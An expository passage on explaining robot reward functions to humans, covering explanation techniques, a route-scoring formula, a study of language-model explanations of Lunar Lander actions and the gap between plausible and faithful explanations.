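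Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose better ways to test understanding. They divide explanation techniques into "feature space" and "policy space". The names are confusing here because their "features" are the quantities a reward function scores, such as closeness to a crate, not sensor inputs. Feature space techniques show people the reward weights, a selection of them, or a simpler version that merges several into one. Policy space techniques show behaviour, such as the best and worst routes, a strategy summary or decomposed Q-values.

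To find out what people have learned, they suggest four tasks: describing how the robot decides, choosing and weighting the relevant features from a list, picking the best of several routes, and demonstrating the best route. The last of these gets a score based on how much reward the person's route would earn:

score = 1 − (R_best − R_person) / R_best

In the storeroom, the detour was worth 2.47 points and the direct route 0.39. Someone who thought the robot should drive straight past the crate would score 1 − (2.47 − 0.39) / 2.47, or about 0.16. The formula only works when the best route has a positive reward. If a robot receives only penalties, with −10 for the best route and −20 for a worse one, the worse route scores 2 and the best route scores 1.

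*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports such an experiment. People understood a reward function less well, and reported a higher workload, when it had more features. Showing the weights directly was effective for both simple and complicated functions, but workload was higher when people received complete or nearly complete information. Merging features into broader concepts worked better than any other method except showing the weights, and it also lowered workload for complicated functions.

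This suggests giving an engineer the full list and a co-worker a shorter one with broader categories. However, a broad category such as "travel costs" could hide the crate penalty, so anything that affects people's safety should probably keep its own name.

For the turn south, the two might see something like this:

| | Co-worker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| At the turn | "Going round the crate to the west shelf." | The same message, saved in a log |
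| If they ask why | "Going straight on would take me right past the crate." | South minus west: shelf −1.5, steps −1.4, crate +5.0 |
| If they still have doubts | A picture of where the robot detects the crate | The contribution of each sensor to the crate value, with the raw readings |

Nobody has tested this design. The division between co-workers and engineers is also less strict than it looks in the table. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names the feature it is uncertain about and then asks a person to demonstrate the task. The idea is that people will give more useful demonstrations if they know what the robot has trouble with. A co-worker who teaches a robot may therefore need feature-level information that someone who only walks past it doesn't.

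### Sentences written by language models

Language models can turn charts and sensor rankings into sentences like those in the table. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, tested how well they do this on two simulated tasks, cart-pole and Lunar Lander. The researchers gave seven models a description of the task and its goal, the agent's situation and action, and a list of how much each input feature had contributed to the action, then asked them to explain the action in words.

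The researchers gave each explanation up to 2 points for *soundness*, meaning that it correctly described how the action helped the agent reach its goal, and up to 2 for *fidelity*, meaning that it mentioned the features that had contributed most. With a single prompt, these were the average scores of three of the models for Lunar Lander:

| Language model | Soundness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 |
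| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A typical mistake was to reverse the effect of an engine, which someone unfamiliar with the lander could easily miss. Letting GPT-4o criticise and revise its own explanations raised its scores to 1.84 and 1.69. Training the small LLaMA model on 500 checked examples raised its scores to 1.90 and 1.81. These models are all from 2024, and o1-preview made no mistakes, so writing correct sentences about a task this simple is no longer the main difficulty.

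The greater difficulty is that a perfect score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Suppose a lander has learned to avoid the landing pad. "It pushes left to move away from the pad" would be true, but it would get 0 for soundness because it contradicts the intended goal, and any unsound explanation also gets 0 for fidelity. A false but sensible explanation that the lander is heading for the pad could get full marks. The language model is given the intended goal in advance and has to explain how the action serves it, so its explanations are unlikely to reveal that the agent learned a different one.

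Fidelity also has a limit, because the researchers compared the sentences with the list of contributions, not with the agent itself. If the list is misleading, a sentence that repeats it accurately will be too. A person who sees only the sentence may also miss warning signs in the numbers, such as two features with nearly equal contributions or a choice that the agent almost didn't make.

People may like explanations that are unrelated to how a robot decides. In one experiment described by Kerzel and colleagues, 92 people watched two virtual NICO robots play a board game against each other. Both robots used the same learned agent, but one gave reasons for its moves, which came from hand-written rules and didn't reflect the agent's calculations. People rated the robot that explained its moves as more human-like, with an average score of 12.42 against 10.97 for the other.

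In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots understand each other's minds, including the one by Kerzel and colleagues. None had checked whether the explanations matched the robot's actual reasoning.

The 2026 work discussed earlier offers two ways to check explanations, testing them as rules and comparing a language model's notes with known failures. A robotics team could also try a simpler check by giving the language model the feature contributions from a different decision. If it still writes that the robot turned to avoid the crate, it probably got the reason from the task description and not from the robot.
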